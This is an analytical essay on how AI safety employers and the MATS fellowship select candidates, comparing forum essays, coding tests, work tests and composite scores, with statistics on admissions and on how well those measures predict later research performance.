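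Hobbhahn compares two imaginary candidates for a job in interpretability. Both have a decent background in machine learning and care about the organisation's mission. Candidate A has interesting ideas for projects. Candidate B also has good ideas, and has spent three months on an interpretability project, published the code and written a report. The employer can judge B's skills much more accurately, and knows that B can finish things and probably enjoys the work. Hobbhahn thinks those three months make a huge difference to the employer, even though they are short compared with the five or so years of education that both candidates have.

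Someone whose portfolio consists of essays about possible experiments looks much like Candidate A. For a theory job, though, Hobbhahn's reasoning would favour a good essay, because the essay is the sample closest to the work. The same reasoning would count against an engineer who applied with only code.

Hobbhahn also valued public writing. Several people and organisations had invited Hobbhahn to apply for a position or help with a project, and almost all of them mentioned one of Hobbhahn's public blog posts as the reason. This directly supports the idea that posts help people get noticed, though the evidence comes from only one person.

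Hobbhahn believed that hiring in AI safety was mostly fair, partly because the people who got the jobs Hobbhahn had wanted seemed clearly better suited to them. But employers and successful candidates rarely find out how well the rejected candidates would have done. In the comments, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed Hobbhahn's suggestion that applicants who fail at the first stage are clearly not ready. Nanda had screened many CVs and found the process very noisy, and said it tended to favour credentials and other easily recognised signs of ability. As a MATS mentor, Nanda learned far more from a ten-hour task, and accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper. Hobbhahn softened the passage in response.

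Other employers describe similar evidence. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers struggled most to find people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. Candidates could show a strong record through years of experience or "a few impressive projects". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, also found that experienced researchers were scarce, but it drew partly on BlueDot and the MATS interviews, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

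### What advertisements for empirical roles ask for

Of the employers whose job advertisements and careers pages were consulted here, Anthropic comes closest to asking for a forum portfolio. It tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or contributions to open-source software at the top of their CV. An engineer can therefore list code as prominently as a theorist lists an essay. Candidates for technical jobs then have to program live in an interview, so a good post may help them get the interview but won't be enough to pass it.

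Anthropic's individual job advertisements also combine coding with writing. In one for its interpretability team, Anthropic says that everyone on the team writes code and runs experiments. Applicants must be familiar with Python, and Anthropic wants people who like writing up their results, even when an experiment finds nothing. In another advertisement, Anthropic lists research papers as something strong candidates may have written, but does not require them.

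Redwood Research mixes the two kinds of work even more. Its *Member of Technical Staff* job description begins with conceptual work, in which staff think through threat models and analyse possible countermeasures, "through empirical methods or otherwise". But the job also requires skills in machine learning, software engineering and communication, as well as a deep interest in AI safety. MATS gives Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as an example of a Connector, so even an organisation led by a conceptual thinker can want staff who program.

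Google DeepMind does not ask for blog posts or writing samples. It strongly encourages applicants to add a note to their CV, with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join. It wants blunt language and is happy with bullet points. The team finds it especially hard to tell from a CV whether someone shares its concern about extreme risks from AI, so applicants need to explain that concern if their previous jobs don't show it.

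A forum post could also provide this evidence, which may be its main use to someone applying for an engineering job. It can show that an engineer understands the field and cares about it, while other parts of the hiring process test programming ability. But two honest paragraphs may do almost as well, and an engineer with little free time can write them in an evening.

The table shows how four employers assess applicants. Three are hiring mainly for technical work: Google DeepMind, the non-profit FAR.AI in its *Research Scientist* advertisement, and METR, which measures what AI models can do. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* (2026) is for a mainly conceptual job.

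| Employer | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | CV and short note; screening interview; about four further interviews; team-matching interviews |
| FAR.AI, *Research Scientist* | 72-minute programming assessment; short call; two one-hour interviews; paid trial of one to two weeks |
| METR | Usually some of these: programming screen, take-home test, interviews, in-person trial of about two days |
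| Resolution, philosophy | CV with links to publications; cover letter of up to 500 words; interview; paid, timed work test; sometimes further conversations; references |

In all four, applicants have to do more than submit good writing. The later steps could correct a first impression that favoured essayists, but only for engineers who get that far.

Advertisements also don't fully reflect how employers choose. A manager may be impressed by a candidate's blog even if the advertisement never mentioned blogs, as seems to have happened with the engineer who later heard that a blog post had helped. Employers' descriptions suggest that such posts are optional for empirical roles, but they don't show how often a post decides between closely matched candidates.

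### What conceptual employers ask for

Employers of theorists also want more than good essays. The Alignment Research Center says that most of its successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience of empirical machine learning helps but is not necessary. Most staff first join as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, which lets both sides judge whether they suit each other. Someone who writes persuasive essays about AI risk but can't do the mathematics would probably not be kept on.

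Forethought places more value on the qualities an essay shows. It wanted senior fellows with a strong record of original research, their own views on what matters most, and the ability to write clearly. A good forum portfolio could show all three. Junior fellows needed less of a research record, but Forethought looked for people who had become obsessed with a project and done it well, even if the project wasn't research.

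Resolution's philosophers will study questions such as what it means for an AI model to be honest and what would count as moral competence in a model. Applicants should have a PhD in a relevant field or a record of rigorous research. They can show their interest in alignment through earlier publications, relevant experience, or a clear explanation of why they want to change direction. Although writing is a large part of this job, Resolution sets its own test instead of relying on what applicants have already written.

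Job titles can make the demand for conceptual research look larger than it is. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* page lists two research jobs, "Empirical Researcher" and "Researcher, Conceptual Reasoning Capabilities", both paying $350,000 to $850,000 a year. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes a fellowship in the same area as the second job, where the aim is to measure and improve how well AI models reason about questions whose answers are hard to check. Much of the work involves building datasets, which takes some conceptual thought, or testing whether training methods improve the models' scores. By the definition used here, most of that is empirical research on a conceptual subject.

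Demand for theorists is growing in at least one place. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on its recruiting success and computing needs. Resolution invites applications from theorists, and from experimenters and engineers who want more rigorous work. At its launch, it hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and said that no large alignment organisation then focused on theory. It did not plan to hire early-career people who would need substantial mentoring, and acknowledged that competing for experienced researchers might leave beginners with fewer opportunities. A newcomer whose only evidence of ability is a set of promising essays may therefore gain little from the new money, at least at first.

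## How do training programmes choose people, and who gets in?

Newcomers who can't yet get a job or a grant often apply to a training programme. A good programme gives them a mentor whose recommendation employers will trust, so if a programme favoured essayists, that bias would affect hiring even by employers who never read an essay. MATS, the best-documented case found so far, at first chose people mainly on what they wrote. It has since added programming tests, a test of research judgement and a central scoring system.

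### From written questions to programming tests

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the early ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) programmes. For the second, in summer 2022, applicants had to answer written questions from individual mentors, who included John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. *SERI MATS Program*, which announced the next cohort, warned that the questions might be hard. That cohort's mentors ranged from theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy to experimenters such as Neel Nanda. In 2023, MATS still judged applicants mainly on their answers to these questions and on relevant research experience, according to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*.

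Set questions are fairer than forum portfolios in that every applicant has to answer them, so an engineer isn't ruled out for lack of old posts. But written answers may still show a theorist's strengths better than an engineer's.

MATS added a programming test in winter 2023–24. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that Ethan Perez suggested CodeSignal, a company that sells timed programming tests. The test covered general programming, not machine learning. MATS could afford it for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors first had to read the applications and choose who would take it. An engineer who wrote a weak application might never have taken the test, even though it would have suited them better.

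Of the people MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score on the programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors evidently ended up with strong programmers, but the test may not have been the reason, since good programmers may also have had better research records. Mentors rejected some people with perfect scores. Two mentors accepted a disproportionate share of the scholars with lower scores. One of them had rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, and later told MATS they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

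Of the 429 people who applied, 15% got in, though individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. One mentor described one or two scholars as "hidden talents" whose poor communication, among other things, kept them from being great researchers. Those scholars got in, but selecting people by their written answers could easily miss others like them.

In 2025, mentors again judged their own applicants mainly on written answers and research experience, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*. Nanda ran a separate process that combined writing with experiments. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes the ideal applicant as someone who forms a hypothesis about how a model works, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the results clearly. An engineer with no forum posts could therefore show Nanda an experiment.

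### Central scoring in 2026

Before summer 2026, each MATS stream (one mentor's or team's group) largely chose its own people. For that summer, MATS screened applicants centrally before the streams reviewed them. Most of what is known about the results comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS application data, posted in May 2026. It brings together 31 short studies covering five cohorts. It was apparently written with AI help, since its technical notes cite a type of instruction file that Anthropic's coding tool reads.

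Some of its written summaries contradict its tables. One describes streams working on AI control and oversight as strongly averse to mathematical skill, while the table shows a slight preference for it. The tables are safer to rely on, but they use different definitions of the final stage, so one lists 638 empirical applicants at that stage and another lists 791.

Applicants to MATS began by describing their background and motivation and choosing one or more tracks (broad research areas). A language model rejected about 10% of applicants for clearly falling short. Language models then graded the rest, and MATS sent the highest scorers on to the streams. Finally, applicants chose streams, which could interview them or set further tests before ranking the people they wanted.

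In the empirical track, MATS decided who would advance mainly by a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). MATS also adjusted the research skills score for relevance to the applicant's chosen streams. Directly related experience counted in full, experience in an adjacent area at 85%, and distant experience at 60%.

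In an invented example scored from 0 to 4, a strong engineer with little research experience gets 4 for both kinds of engineering, 2 for mathematics, 3 for soft skills and 1 for directly relevant research. The formula gives this engineer 3.6 for technical execution and a composite of 2.21. A second applicant gets only 2 for both kinds of engineering but 3 for mathematics, soft skills and research, and ranks higher with a composite of 2.72. The formula thus favours research experience over engineering, though that research could be entirely experimental.

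A low composite score held applicants back but did not exclude all of them. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, almost everyone in the top fifth of empirical applicants by composite score reached the final stage, and streams ranked 29% of that fifth. In the bottom fifth, 16% reached the final stage and streams ranked fewer than 1%.

MATS changed the procedure again for the cohort that starts in January 2027. It asked every applicant for two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, and set a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Some tracks added their own questions. Empirical applicants who advanced then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. The next stage included questions from individual streams, sometimes a longer research proposal, and often interviews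 and work tests, which are graded tasks resembling the job.

A stream's own test can eliminate most of the people who reach it. In summer 2026, a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream used a five-hour research-engineering exercise, so good essays alone would not have been enough to get in. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* records that the stream considered about 600 people. Of the 87 who finished the exercise, six got offers.

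### Do forum posts count?

No published rubric found so far specifies whether a forum post could raise an applicant's research-skills score. The closest guidance is MATS's advice to applicants, which lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects among the things that can show a person does strong research and produces results. A post that reports research therefore probably helps, as does code. MATS separately recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as places to share ideas and get feedback.

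The same MATS advice tells people to publish blog posts partly to "cultivate strong references". According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Much of that gap probably exists because applicants with such a referee have usually worked in the field already. Among empirical applicants who had reached the final stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted who would be ranked.

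MATS also collected writing samples. It ran first samples from 378 people and second samples from 307 through software that detects AI-written text. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* gives these numbers but doesn't name the tracks that asked for samples. They were probably the policy and strategy track and the technical governance track, because only the study of those two tracks examines whether writing samples helped. Empirical applicants also wrote answers to set questions, and the software checked 516 answers to one question and 1,072 to another.

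Even in the policy and governance tracks, good writing did not make up for weak research. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* looked for applicants whom a stream had ranked despite low research scores, and found none among 91. It also measured how well each score separated successful applicants from the others, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC was 0.79 for research skills and 0.66 for analytical communication. It was only 0.53 for a separate writing test, but 82 people completed that test, so few that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.69.

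### Who got in

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants, 189 people ranked by at least one stream, and 126 offers. The table divides them by track, and the same person may appear in more than one row because applicants could choose several tracks.

| Track | Applied | Reached final stage | Ranked by a stream | Got an offer | Offers as share of applicants |
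|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The 6.4% and 5.2% figures understate the extent to which offers went to people interested in experiments. Only 126 people got offers, so at least 17 of the 36 successful applicants who chose theory must also have chosen the empirical track, and some of them may have joined empirical streams.

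Streams ranked 8.7% of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, alone or with other tracks, and 8.1% of the 520 who did not. The gap was wider for offers, which went to 6.4% of the first group and 3.7% of the second. The first group received 107 of the 126 offers, or 85%.

Among applicants who reached the final stage, streams ranked 33% of those who chose theory and 23% of those who chose the empirical track. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got offers, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants. One likely reason is that theory mentors ranked more people than they had room for. Abram Demski and Richard Ngo, who both lead theory streams, each ranked 13 people, more than almost any empirical stream did.

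This evidence doesn't suggest that the programme admits too many theorists, but it can't rule out a bias, because nobody knows how good the rejected applicants were. The balance also depends on MATS's choice of mentors. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS picks its mentors first and then selects fellows to suit them. MATS worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research might steer the whole field. After the winter 2023–24 programme, in which 52% of scholars' presentations featured interpretability, it planned to reduce that area's dominance. If MATS invited twice as many theory mentors, it would presumably admit more theorists even if its tests stayed the same.

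### What helped applicants get ranked

MATS chose the weights in its composite by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would have best predicted which applicants the streams ranked. It used data from 480 empirical applicants who reached the final stage and had complete scores. Streams ranked 65 of them.

| Score | Weight in the composite | Weight that fitted streams' choices |
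|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 |

Research skills mattered most, followed by mathematics, which counted for about three times its weight in the composite. Machine-learning engineering added nothing, which is surprising because MATS says it wants people for this track whose primary tool is machine-learning engineering.

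Mentors may still care whether fellows can train a model. Most of the 480 had already passed a screen that rewarded machine-learning engineering, which removed most of the weakest engineers and so weakened the correlation with engineering skill (an effect called range restriction). The new weights also improved the predictions only slightly, from an AUC of 0.67 to 0.71, and the margins of error overlap heavily.

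MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction. The 393 people who took it had applied to streams that opted in. Streams ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them and 12% of those who fell below. The scores had almost no correlation with the composite, so the test gave MATS information that the composite did not. It lets people with good judgement show it even if they have never published an essay, which is much of what a defender of forum portfolios would want.

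Applicants' views of AI risk mattered too. MATS asked applicants to rank possible risks from AI and compared their order with its own reference order. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose order was closest to the reference and 3.8% of the fifth whose order was furthest from it. Regular forum readers may find it easier to give the expected order, whether or not they have posted. If so, the question could disadvantage an engineer from outside the community, though MATS wants fellows who share its concerns and needs some way to identify them.

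Engineers could also advance without relying on their composite scores. MATS advanced 14 people because their CodeSignal scores were in the top 10%, and streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at the final stage. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares these 14 with the 14 regular applicants who had the lowest composites, none of whom any stream ranked. This comparison flatters the CodeSignal route, because the lowest group averaged 0.06 on the composite, while the CodeSignal group averaged 2.55, slightly above the norm for the final stage. The 36% figure is encouraging but uncertain, because it is based on only 14 people.

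Of the 23 Nanda trainees who were also in the main process, 14 failed its second stage, but eight of those 14 still ended up on a stream's list, mostly through Nanda's separate process. A mentor who had seen people do research therefore wanted some who had been rejected under central scoring. Whether the mentor's judgement or the central scoring was right depends on how the fellows later performed.

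### How streams differed

MATS used one composite score for all empirical applicants, but its streams favoured applicants with different skills. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compared eight interpretability streams, 11 that test models for dangerous capabilities, and 13 that work on control and oversight (keeping AI systems in check even if they are untrustworthy). The next table converts its results into odds, the chance of being ranked divided by the chance of not being ranked. Each figure shows what the odds are multiplied by when an applicant scores one standard deviation higher on that skill and the same on the others.

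| Skill | Interpretability | Dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Interpretability streams strongly preferred mathematicians with research experience. Software engineers, particularly those who scored well for soft skills, would have had better prospects in control and oversight. The capability-evaluation streams had no strong preference for any skill, and soft skills even seemed to count against applicants, though that could easily be chance. Each column uses complete scores for only about 330 people, few of whom were ranked by any stream, and MATS gives no margins of error for these figures.

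Machine-learning engineering helped a little in all three groups, which is another reason to be cautious about its weight of zero in the overall analysis. The differences between the groups also show that "empirical" is too broad a category to determine who is at a disadvantage. An engineer with little mathematics might struggle to enter interpretability, which mainly produces experiments, even if forum essays played no part in selection.

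### Two applicants' accounts

One applicant whom MATS had rejected in earlier rounds received interview invitations from 12 mentors for the summer 2024 cohort, and offers from five. The mentors' application tasks included proposing follow-ups to published research, answering conceptual questions about alignment and coding an experiment. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors, but only three of them offered an interview. The applicant accepted an offer from a different mentor, whose questions they had not had time to answer, but later chose another opportunity. Interviewers were most interested in two empirical projects on the applicant's CV, a benchmark for making models forget what they have learned and work on evaluations at METR. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a more conceptual survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that written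 answers mattered less than they had thought.

Someone who joined OpenAI's safety stream in autumn 2026 came to nearly the opposite conclusion. This applicant had papers in mathematics and automated planning and a software internship, but no machine-learning experience on their CV. They scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which they believed was near the bottom of the range. They wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, and eight rejected them. From the interview with the ninth, they gathered that their essay was the main reason for the invitation.

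The two accounts are consistent if essays matter most for people without relevant experience, since only the first applicant had finished safety projects to show. The successful essay proposed an experiment in detail, unlike the usual argumentative forum post. It included which models the applicant would use, how they would evaluate the results and how intermediate findings would change their plans. A selector could learn a good deal from it about the applicant's experimental judgement, but not whether they could get the code to work.

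Both applicants received offers, so their impressions may not hold for the great majority who didn't. The first spent 31 hours on the process and the second spent 35 to 40, including 20 to 25 on written answers due within about a week. An engineer who is too busy to post on a forum might not have 20 hours for the written answers either.

### How theory streams choose

We found no selection rules for a separate conceptual programme, such as PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), so the nearest contrast is the theory track within MATS. MATS wants its theory fellows to have mathematical maturity, direct their own work and write clearly about abstract ideas. Their background matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work, ideally in writing that selectors can read. A forum post containing a proof or a careful formal definition could directly provide that evidence, but an eloquent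 essay about the dangers of AI probably would not.

Individual mentors also differ in what they look for. Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, describes a good fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so a lot of one cannot fully make up for having almost none of the other. The Alignment Research Center asks for a strong mathematical background. Ngo requires no specific qualifications, looks for very clear and curious thinking, and is open to many ways of showing it. A writer with a good forum portfolio and little mathematics would therefore have the best chance with Ngo.

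Such streams also had fewer applicants to choose from. By the application counts in MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, Demski ranked 13 of his 60 applicants and Ngo ranked 13 of 80. Redwood Research, whose work is mainly empirical, ranked four of 314. But the Alignment Research Center ranked only six of 187, so not all theory streams were easy to get into. The difference may come from who applies, since a stream that requires both philosophy and proofs will deter many people from applying.

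## Do coding and work tests predict research ability better than writing?

MATS's application data show which applicants mentors wanted, but mentors can misjudge who will do good research. To find out whether a test identifies good researchers, a programme has to compare scores with what people later achieve. The strength of that correlation is the test's predictive validity. Nobody seems to have measured it for forum portfolios, but MATS has measured it for a programming test, other parts of its application and written research plans. Psychologists have measured it for most common hiring methods.

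### A test that predicted admission but not ratings

Many applicants to the three MATS cohorts before summer 2026 took the same timed CodeSignal programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their test scores with whether they got in, and with the ratings mentors later gave those who did. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and fit with the programme's mission, and MATS averaged the four ratings.

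| Cohort | Applicants with test scores | AUC for admission | Fellows with both scores and ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with higher test scores were more likely to get in, but fellows with higher scores did not later get better ratings. MATS treats this as one of its most reliable findings and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Selectors in those cohorts could see the scores and probably used them, which would help explain why applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in.

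Taken at face value, the result means that replacing essays with a programming test might admit more engineers but would not improve the research. However, MATS could only rate people it had admitted, and selection can hide a real correlation.

### Why a useful test can look useless

An invented example shows how. Each applicant has a test score T and a record R, which stands for everything else in the application. The two are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Later performance depends equally on both, and also on a lot of luck:

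performance = T + R + noise

If the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.06, T correlates 0.40 with performance among all applicants, which is good for a test used in personnel selection.

The programme now admits the top 10% on T + R. Everyone who gets in has a high total, so the totals vary much less than before (their variance falls from 2 to about 0.34). A trade-off also appears. An applicant with a mediocre test score can get in only with an outstanding record, so T and R, which were unrelated among applicants, have a correlation of about −0.71 among fellows. The fellows with low test scores therefore perform nearly as well as the rest, because their records are better. Dividing the covariance of T and performance by their two standard deviations gives the correlation among fellows:

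0.169 / (0.765 × 2.142) ≈ 0.10

A single MATS cohort could not reliably detect a correlation as small as 0.10. With 70 fellows, the margin of error is about 0.24 either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, MATS would need ratings for about 780 fellows, or six to seven cohorts of 120.

Researchers who study university admissions call this trade-off compensatory selection. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect of indirect range restriction* illustrates it with applicants who make up for a low science test score with high school grades. *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* concludes from simulations that a useless test should correlate negatively with success among the people admitted. In the invented example, if T contributes nothing to performance but the programme still selects on it, the correlation between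 T and performance among fellows is about −0.25. A correlation near zero can therefore be a sign that a test works.

This argument can only partly defend CodeSignal, because the example gives the test more weight than MATS seems to have given it. If the programme selected on T + R, the test would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.87, well above the 0.70 to 0.78 that MATS found. If it counted the record twice as heavily as the test, the AUC would be 0.74, which is within that range. The table shows the correlation to expect among fellows under each rule.

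| Selection rule | Test that correlates 0.40 among applicants | Useless test |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% on T + R | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Top 10% on T + 2R | +0.25 | −0.17 |

Weighted by cohort size, MATS's three correlations average about −0.09, and the true value probably lies between −0.23 and +0.05. Under the second rule, that is too low for a test with a validity of 0.40, but it is compatible with a validity between zero and about 0.2. The model is crude, and it ignores the perfect scores of many past fellows, which make it harder for any test to separate them. Still, CodeSignal probably predicts mentors' ratings weakly at best, though MATS's data do not show that it predicts nothing.

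The same caution applies to essays. If a programme selected partly on essays and then found that its best writers did no better than its worst, that wouldn't show that writing doesn't matter, because the worst writers probably got in because of their code or a strong reference. The same selection effect may explain why a mentor remembers a brilliant fellow with a clumsy application.

### What the mentors were rating

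The separate ratings offer some evidence of a trade-off. CodeSignal scores were almost uncorrelated with research execution in all three cohorts (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04), but more negatively correlated with mission alignment (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). The correlation with mission alignment is more likely to be negative because applicants with less obvious commitment needed better test scores to get in than because programming skill makes people care less about AI safety.

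Half of the average rating is based on knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, criteria that again may favour regular forum readers over engineers from outside the community. The rating is a biased measure for comparing essays with programming tests, and it probably favours the essays.

The individual ratings are hard to separate, however. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in ratings in each of four cohorts, and that all four ratings contributed to it about equally. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. Some fellows may really be good at everything. The natural way to check the two-ability model behind the bias claim would be to see whether programming tests predict experimental ability while essays predict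 conceptual ability, but ratings that overlap this much are little use for that, whatever the cause.

The five-hour research-engineering exercise for the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream, designed independently of MATS, measured experimental skill more directly. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that CodeSignal scores correlated +0.15 with the results of the 87 people who finished the exercise, compared with +0.05 for the composite score. The margin of error for the CodeSignal correlation runs from −0.08 to +0.36, so this is only weak evidence that one programming test predicts another.

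Mathematical skill did worse. When MATS compared the top and bottom halves on the exercise, its AUC was only 0.34, so the better mathematician was usually in the bottom half. Again, strong mathematicians may have reached this stage with weaker engineering because their mathematics made up for it. But the result suggests that a selector who wants engineers should not treat general technical brilliance as a substitute for engineering skill.

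### What else predicted success at MATS

Other parts of the application besides CodeSignal also predicted ratings poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the features available for each cohort and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that they account for. The results were 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, based on 55 to 67 fellows per cohort.

Even these figures are too high, because a formula fitted to so few people will partly fit noise. For the earliest cohort MATS apparently used five measures, and five columns of random numbers would have produced an R² of about 0.09 on average. For the other two it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation, and nine random columns would have produced about 0.14 and 0.17. The applications to the later cohorts therefore contained some useful information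 about who would impress a mentor, but MATS found no measure that strongly predicted this in all three cohorts.

Most of the useful information seems to have come from people who read the applications. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four scores from human reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variation in two cohorts. A language model's counts of the skills each applicant was familiar with, had applied or had mastered explained 5% and 6%, about what chance would give. MATS points out that this isn't a fair test of its newer system, which does much more than count. The result is still a reason not to judge applicants by how many programming languages they know or forum posts they have written.

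Publication is a more objective outcome than a mentor's opinion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to predicting which fellows in the two latest cohorts would publish. The combined features gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. However, MATS tested its formulas on the same people it had used to fit them, sometimes as few as 21, so new fellows would be harder to predict. It also had little time to observe the ninth cohort, in which 12 of 87 people had published anything.

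Unsurprisingly, people who have published go on to publish again, but this doesn't help a newcomer with no papers. Publication also suits experimenters better than theorists as a measure of success. MATS's tracker counts papers and citations, so it might show no output for a fellow who spent their time writing an influential series of forum posts.

The plans that fellows write during the programme are the closest thing to a test of research writing. Reviewers grade them, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the grades with mentors' ratings. The correlations were +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in successive cohorts, an average of about 0.13. The grades' correlations with publication were all close to zero. MATS changed its grading rules between cohorts, and the most ambitious version of the rules did worst.

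The comparison between 0.13 for written plans and −0.09 for CodeSignal is unfair, so it doesn't show that writing is the better predictor. MATS had selected fellows partly on their programming scores, but could not have selected them on plans they had not yet written. The plans also came later, after fellows had worked with a mentor who may have improved them. Neither measure looks good enough to use alone for choosing people.

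The short test of research taste is more promising. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the test in predicting which applicants a stream would rank. The composite score, an elaborate assessment of applicants' backgrounds, had an AUC of 0.62 among the same 393 people. The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so combining them should raise the AUC to about 0.68.

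But so far this shows only that the test predicts what streams want. The streams had asked for the test and may have ranked people partly on its results. MATS had no ratings for that summer's fellows when it did the analysis, so the test could still turn out like CodeSignal, which also predicted admission.

### Recognising experimenters and theorists

MATS concluded from its 2024 interviews that Iterators are fairly easy to recognise. They have usually proved themselves in another field first, often as productive engineers. MATS would expect a postdoc who has produced many more papers or code contributions than another, of similar quality and in the same time in academia, to be the better Iterator. It would also prefer the faster of two people with the same CodeSignal score. The later results give some reason to doubt this preference for speed, although MATS compared ratings with scores,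 not speed.

Connectors are much harder to recognise. Often nobody sees their potential until they are already contributing to the field or regularly talking to people in it. A few interviewees thought a test of general intelligence, or even CodeSignal, would identify them. The most common view was that several experts need to talk with a candidate at length, usually over weeks. One interviewee suggested a programme looking for Connectors should interview everyone who passed an initial screen, and some mentors were already interviewing more than a tenth of their applicants.

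If that is right, essays may be a poor way to find even good theorists. An essay presents one finished argument, perhaps after friends have removed the worst mistakes. It doesn't show how many bad ideas the author had first, whether they can abandon a bad one, or whether they will have another good one. A selector who relied on essays might therefore recruit too many theorists and still miss the best of them, which would be worse than the bias critics describe because even conceptual research wouldn't benefit.

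One advantage of a forum portfolio over a single essay is that it includes comments. The interviewees thought that Connectors develop their ideas by debating regularly with knowledgeable people, and on a forum some of that debate is public. A selector can see how a writer replied to the strongest objection, and whether their next post took it into account. A year of such exchanges is the closest written substitute for several weeks of conversation. However, reading them takes much longer than checking a karma score, and a busy selector will be tempted to check the score instead.

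All of this reflects interviewees' impressions. MATS has not checked whether long conversations identify Connectors better than essays do, and an expert who enjoys talking to someone may just be responding to their charm.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Psychologists have much more data on ordinary jobs. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which candidates answer the same planned questions and are scored in the same way, had the highest average correlation with performance, at 0.42. Tests of job-specific knowledge averaged 0.40, work samples, in which people carry out part of the job, averaged 0.33, and unstructured interviews averaged 0.19.

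These figures are lower than psychologists' earlier estimates. The estimate for work samples fell by 0.21 because Sackett and colleagues replaced a 1974 review with a newer analysis. The estimates for several other methods fell because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. They took large corrections from studies that test applicants and follow those who get the job, then also applied them to studies of people who are already employed. Most studies are of the second kind, and restriction in them is usually slight because the employer chose those people in some other way. Range restriction can hide a real correlation, but how much it does so depends on how people were selected, so it doesn't explain every weak result.

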